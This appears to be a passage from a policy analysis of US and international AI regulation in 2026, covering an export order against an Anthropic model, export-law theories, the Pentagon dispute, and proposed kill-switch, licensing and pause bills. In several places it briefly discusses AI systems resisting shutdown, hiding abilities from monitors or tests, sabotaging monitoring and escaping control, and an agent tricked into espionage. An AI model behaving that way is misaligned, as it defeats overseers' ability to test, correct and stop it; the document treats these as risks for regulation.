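David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said officials used export law only as a last resort.

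Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop. After two more weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do everything the technique had got Fable to do.

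The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic, although the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Other researchers can check its claim about weaker models, whereas the government published no evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026), but he didn't describe that evaluation.

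The government's broader worry had some basis. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. So foreign spies had already misused a weaker Anthropic model. The official quoted by Axios said Fable had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. If that was the real aim, the order was meant to gain time, and it mattered less how serious one technique was. But the order also took Mythos away for two weeks from the partners who were using it to find and fix weaknesses.

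### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The June order relied on the assumption that letting a foreigner use an AI model works the same way. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of it.

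The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. Still, Rozenshtein points out that the order could have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from working on it.

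Some answers might count as controlled technology too. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and certain hacking tools are on the control list, so an answer that explained how to build one could be an export. That would justify blocking those particular answers. To block every answer, including recipes and tax advice, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

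The order relied on the third and broadest theory, that using the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who types a question never sees the weights or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. According to Mondaq, it had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

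The government's best reply probably relies on distillation. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then selling those answers gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With great effort, programmers can reconstruct something like the original source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. This argument is strong legally but less persuasive as policy, because distillation may have let rivals make up half of the American lead, and nobody claims that reverse engineering software has had such a large effect.

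One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer. Rozenshtein found the government's legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain".

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose programmers in Canada had lost access to the models, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. The government withdrew the order a week later and Legion dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again, and another short order might also end before a judge could rule on it.

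The November chip rule extends the theory from AI models to computing power. BIS used to say that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant policy change. The rule has a somewhat stronger basis than the June order because it attaches conditions to chips that do cross a border. BIS also published it and invited comments, though only after it took effect.

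### A company already in dispute with the government

Many people doubted the stated reason for the June order because the government had been fighting Anthropic since February. The company, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The designation kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

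The Pentagon's stated reason was that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California called the designation under the first law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge held that openly enforcing a contract's terms is neither. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic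 Ban*). The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged it not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

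The appeals court's reading could affect AI safety well beyond this dispute. Developers make models safer largely by training them to refuse certain requests. If every built-in refusal counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any careful developer it disagreed with. Within four months, the government penalised Anthropic once for refusals it considered too strict and once for safeguards it considered too weak.

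The evidence on whether politics drove the June order is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it proved the Pentagon was right to kick Anthropic "out of our building". The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, since the government asked OpenAI that same month to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The government also ended the controls within three weeks, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to ruin Anthropic.

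The motive may never be clear, but the procedure would have allowed a political order as easily as an honest one. BIS published no criteria, and Kessler said that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Within a week of the order, members of both parties had asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026). Kessler answered in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the review scheme set up by executive order that June. The scheme is voluntary, but companies that know about those tools may not regard it that way.

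### Allies lose access

The order applied to allies and rivals alike. Australian security agencies had received access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks earlier. At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, both the American companies and the economies that depend on them would suffer.

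Competitors quickly used the controls to promote their own models. On June 13 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that no border could restrict. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order probably changed the advertising more than the products, because no company can train a model so quickly, though Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, where the Chinese share of use among the top models rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026. Much of that increase must have come before June, and Chinese models are also cheaper.

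Allies have few alternatives to American models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and many national projects start from an American or Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, and Singapore moved its national model to Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models running on their own machines as a backup. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but the most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An ally that adopts Kimi K3 to protect itself from another letter like the one in June would rely on a model with weaker safeguards than the one Washington withdrew.

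## What rules lie between ordinary regulation and security controls?

In June 2026 Commerce officials stopped Anthropic's models with a law written for exports, because no federal law dealt directly with dangerous AI models. The alternatives range from a duty to publish test results to a ban backed by prison sentences. Most are still bills, and Congress had passed none of them by early December. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

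### Review by invitation, and duties to publish

The lightest measure is the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2, 2026. Officials are building a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. If a model scores above a secret threshold, they will ask its developer for up to 30 days' access before anyone else gets the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It suggests that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies' money, check the results. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

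If extinction risk were real, officials would learn about models' hacking ability from this review but gain no power to act. The review also doesn't test whether a model can help design a pathogen. Participating companies would be delayed by a month at most if the risk weren't real.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes disclosure compulsory. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster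 bill on AI*.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what many frontier companies were already doing. The law therefore places little burden on companies, but it also does little to change their behaviour. A company could publish an honest account of a dangerous model and release the model the same day, as long as its own plan allowed this. Disclosure might still prevent a disaster if someone with the power to intervene reads the account in time.

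The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though a developer can try to show that its model doesn't. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue and orders to restrict or withdraw a model. But the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it offers little protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory in California before anyone sells it.

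### Power to stop a model

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

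Critics called Anthropic's draft bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than its main rival in the House. Bullock added, as quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that limiting the emergency power might make sense to someone who takes safety seriously but doesn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after its year of disputes with the government, though limiting the power would also serve its commercial interest.

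Anthropic promised revisions within days, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican, would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off particular users or turn the whole system off. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the secretary wouldn't suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

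The bill would cover some incidents that injure no one, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut down or hiding an ability from its monitors. This makes it more useful against extinction than its name suggests, because officials could act on early signs of trouble. But the definition also includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software failures.

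An off switch costs little to maintain. Under the bill, officials must consider whether using it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The switch works only while the company controls every copy of the system. It can't stop people from running weights they have downloaded, or shut down a system that has copied itself to someone else's machines.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), places more duties on larger developers. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it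 must also hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator reports at least every six months and examines the company's internal use of its models as well as its products.

The evaluator decides whether the company has reduced the risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. This is a cost-benefit test, and the risk of extinction would dominate it. If the deaths of all Americans count as a $3.4 quadrillion loss, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would fail if it had more than a 1 in 34,000 chance of causing them. No evaluator can measure a risk that small, so the result would depend on judgement.

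Under the bill as drafted, failing the test wouldn't stop a release. The bill would fine companies that refuse access, skip reports or mislead officials, but not for a bad assessment alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* sums up the bill as letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

For those events, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development if the secretary preliminarily determines that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and in an urgent case the company gets no warning. It can last 45 days, during which courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the department must show "adequate evidence", but the secretary chooses the hearing officer. A final order lasts 90 days and is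 renewable, but a court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

The June export controls lasted 18 days. Under this bill, the government could take a model away for more than twice that long before a judge reviewed the reasons. But the secretary would have to send Congress written reasons within three days and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Critics attacked a similar restriction in Anthropic's draft, though the FRONTIER Act would replace the lost powers with a much faster one.

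If extinction risk weren't real, the assessments would waste fairly little money. Suppose they cost each of ten companies $50 million a year. That $500 million total would be worth paying if it cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 7 million. A mistaken emergency order suspending a model would cost far more, because a business that had built its products on the model might have to stop work.

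### A pause and a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds people at most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new cabinet department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Companies would then need authorisation to develop such models and approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could get 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing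 nuclear weapons.

This is the only one of these bills that would require permission before training. If the danger came from a system that no one could control once it existed, the other American bills might take effect too late. This bill's success would depend on officials recognising a dangerous plan and on what other countries do. American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six to eight months, so a pause longer than that could give China the lead. Chinese developers would slow down too, because they copy from American models, but they wouldn't stop. The bill makes international agreements a goal of American policy but doesn't make the pause depend on them.

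Some of its wording could backfire. Companies couldn't modify or fine-tune covered models during the pause. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of attack. The pause also ends only when the department is fully staffed, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The definition of superintelligence might also include existing systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the definition's criteria the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation, and OpenAI's agents showed the second ability in July.

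A pause in AI development would be costly if extinction risk weren't real. If it delayed half of a 2 percent gain in American output, it would cost about $300 billion a year. To justify that cost, it would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by at least 1 in 11,000.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | Court review | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review, in force | Secret test of hacking ability | Nobody has to prove anything | NSA director decides which models qualify | Little to review | No power to stop a release |
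| SB 53, in force, and RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations; main duties depend on revenue | State must prove a breach | Company decides on release | Court sets any penalty | Company reports the incident |
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer must assess and reduce risks | European Commission | EU courts | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
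| Anthropic draft, not introduced | Large training runs by large companies | Government must prove imminent danger | Federal judge | Required before any suspension | Commerce Department asks the judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act, in the House | $100 million of compute and $500 million in revenue | Government must find that an incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order | Immediate shutdown |
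| FRONTIER Act, in the House | 10^26 operations; further duties depend on size | Government must support an emergency order with evidence | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order | Immediate suspension for up to 45 days |
| Sanders-Casar bill, in committee | 10^25 operations; any superintelligence | Developer must obtain approval | New AI department | Probably the usual review of agency decisions | Department can disconnect or disable a system |

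The midterm elections improved the chances of some of these bills. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks requirements for off switches and incident reports might get that many votes, but doubts that rules strong enough to slow the race would pass. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were also drafting a bill in September, though Semafor reported that its text wasn't public.

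### When the experts can't tell

The difference between Anthropic's draft and prior approval matters most for models whose danger is uncertain. Suppose evaluators estimate a one in four chance that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. Half the experts they consult disagree, and a proper experiment would take four months.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the department could refuse approval, and the company would have to wait for the experiment. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release the model, and the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. The company's lawyers would call the experts who disagreed, and the government might well lose. Prior approval would needlessly delay the benefits of a safe model by four months, while the draft would allow the release of a dangerous one before anyone had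 the evidence to stop it.

The objection that courts are too slow is weaker. Federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day, sometimes without hearing from the other side. Anthropic (2026) also suggested, in the June policy framework behind its draft, that the government might impose provisional measures when a catastrophe is imminent and let a court decide afterwards whether to keep them.

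The requirement of imminence is harder to defend. Extinction would easily exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, but a model that slowly gained influence over a company's other systems, or behaved well for years before its aims changed, might present no imminent danger on any particular day. The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of this weakness. It counts a "present or impending" risk as imminent, but only if a single incident could cause the harm.

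According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted courts to be able to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. A judge can check whether required safeguards are missing without deciding whether a disaster is near, so a revised bill built on that test would close much of the gap. Similarly, under the June framework, an agency could go to court if a company had skipped an evaluation or hadn't given the evaluator enough time.

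### Compute, company size or measured ability

Every rule needs a criterion for which models it covers. Compute is the most popular choice because a developer can estimate it before training and officials can check it against chips and electricity bills. A statutory threshold of 10^26 operations is also less open to dispute than a phrase like "highly capable".

Compute is a poor guide to danger, though, partly because better methods keep reducing the amount needed. A company can also stop just short of the limit, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the larger model's compute wouldn't count. The compute used to run a finished model wouldn't count either, although letting it work for longer, or running hundreds of copies together, can make it much more capable. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved about 700 agents.

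The FRONTIER Act makes this worse because officials could raise the compute limit but never lower it. Raising it would keep harmless models exempt as compute gets cheaper. But if a new method made dangerous models possible at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the secretary would adjust the limit every year. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its limit at $100 million of compute at market prices, so its limit in operations rises automatically as chips improve. If prices halved every two years, $100 million would buy four times as many operations after four years.

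Thresholds based on company size protect small firms from the compliance costs that worry economists, but they can miss a dangerous company that is well funded. Suppose a laboratory raises $20 billion from investors and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act's audits would not cover it, because they apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, though the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it at all. Anthropic's framework would close this gap by covering a company with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending.

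David Sacks, the former White House adviser, complained that a lower limit in Anthropic's draft would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). If the draft keeps the framework's size limits, it would apply to few start-ups.

Measured ability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but developers can measure it fully only after training. It also requires good tests. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, and outsiders can't check whether secret ones, such as those in the voluntary federal review, measure the right thing. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use compute to decide which developers to watch and an assessment of the danger to decide what happens next, which is probably the best arrangement available. Anthropic's framework would also start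 with compute and might add an ability limit later.

### What a model adds

Lawmakers also have to choose whether to control every dangerous ability a model has or only what it adds to the abilities people already have. A model that recites a dangerous recipe from a library book adds almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both exclude information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The comparison is therefore with sources such as books and websites, so a developer couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's model already gives the same help.

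The choice of baseline would have mattered in June, when Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything the reported technique had got Fable to do. Suppose an untrained person has a 1 percent chance of making a certain weapon with a library, 3 percent with the best open-weight model and 3.5 percent with a new model. The new model raises the chance by 2.5 percentage points compared with the library, but by only half a point compared with the open-weight model. If the person can already download the open-weight model, blocking the new one lowers their chance by only that half point.

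A rule that always compared new models with existing ones would let the danger build up. If ten developers in turn each added half a point, every release would look minor, but together they would add five points. Comparing them with books avoids this, though it can mean blocking a model that makes almost no difference by itself. A regulator could address both problems by setting the baseline on a fixed date and moving it only when defences improve.

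The added-ability test makes much less sense for loss of control. A criminal needs only one model that explains how to make a weapon, so a second adds little. But every system that might escape is a separate danger. If ten systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent. So a developer shouldn't be able to excuse a system that resists shutdown by showing that a rival's system does too.

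### Rules that wait for a test result

A government could keep the rules light until tests reveal a danger it named in advance. For example, a company might at first need only to publish its test results. If tests showed that a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, the company would have to guard the weights closely and vet users. If a model sabotaged its own monitoring in a test, the company would need permission even to keep using it internally. Sceptics and worried people could agree to such a rule before testing, since each side expects the results to support its view.

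Restrictions could also depend on the precautions a company has taken. Wiblin suggests that Congress might require AI companies to secure their weights against theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. Inspectors can check locks and networks more easily than they can predict what a model will do.

Conditional rules cost much less than permanent ones if the danger isn't real, but they rely on the tests. Suppose strict controls cost $100 billion a year, and there is a one in five chance that the next models are dangerous. The tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models and wrongly condemn one in ten safe ones. The controls would then apply 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent of the time, saving $74 billion a year on average. But there is a 2 percent chance (0.2 × 0.1) that the models are dangerous and the tests miss it. If permanent controls would have prevented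 the disaster, the saving is worth the risk only if

0.02 × chance that a missed danger kills everyone × $3.4 quadrillion < $74 billion

That chance has to be below about 1 in 900, or about 1 in 90 if permanent controls would have removed only a tenth of the risk. Conditional rules therefore suit catastrophes that humanity would survive, where a missed danger does limited harm. For extinction risk, they make sense only if the tests are very reliable or if strict controls remove too little of the risk to be worth imposing permanently.

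The tests could be unreliable because a capable model might hide an ability during testing, and because companies have a reason not to test thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act penalizes false statements, but a company that runs weak tests can honestly report finding nothing. Evaluators could test more thoroughly, but the companies would pay them under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

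### Limits agreed among companies

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that wanted to pass a limit would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

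OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, or how badly it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity's advantage over the other triggers is that developers can track it during training and often predict it beforehand. It also reflects gains from better methods, which a compute limit doesn't measure.

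Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep building more dangerous agents without ever reaching a limit on perplexity alone. Also testing those skills would help, but it would bring back the problem of measuring ability after training.

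An agreement like this would at least apply to models before release, but it would have to bind every company near the frontier, including Chinese ones and any new laboratory that refused to sign. American companies might need the government's permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. If extinction risk were real, companies would be most tempted to leave when the next model could give them a decisive lead, and a voluntary agreement has no penalty large enough to stop them. A law could impose such a penalty, and the companies' measurements could help officials decide where to set the limit.
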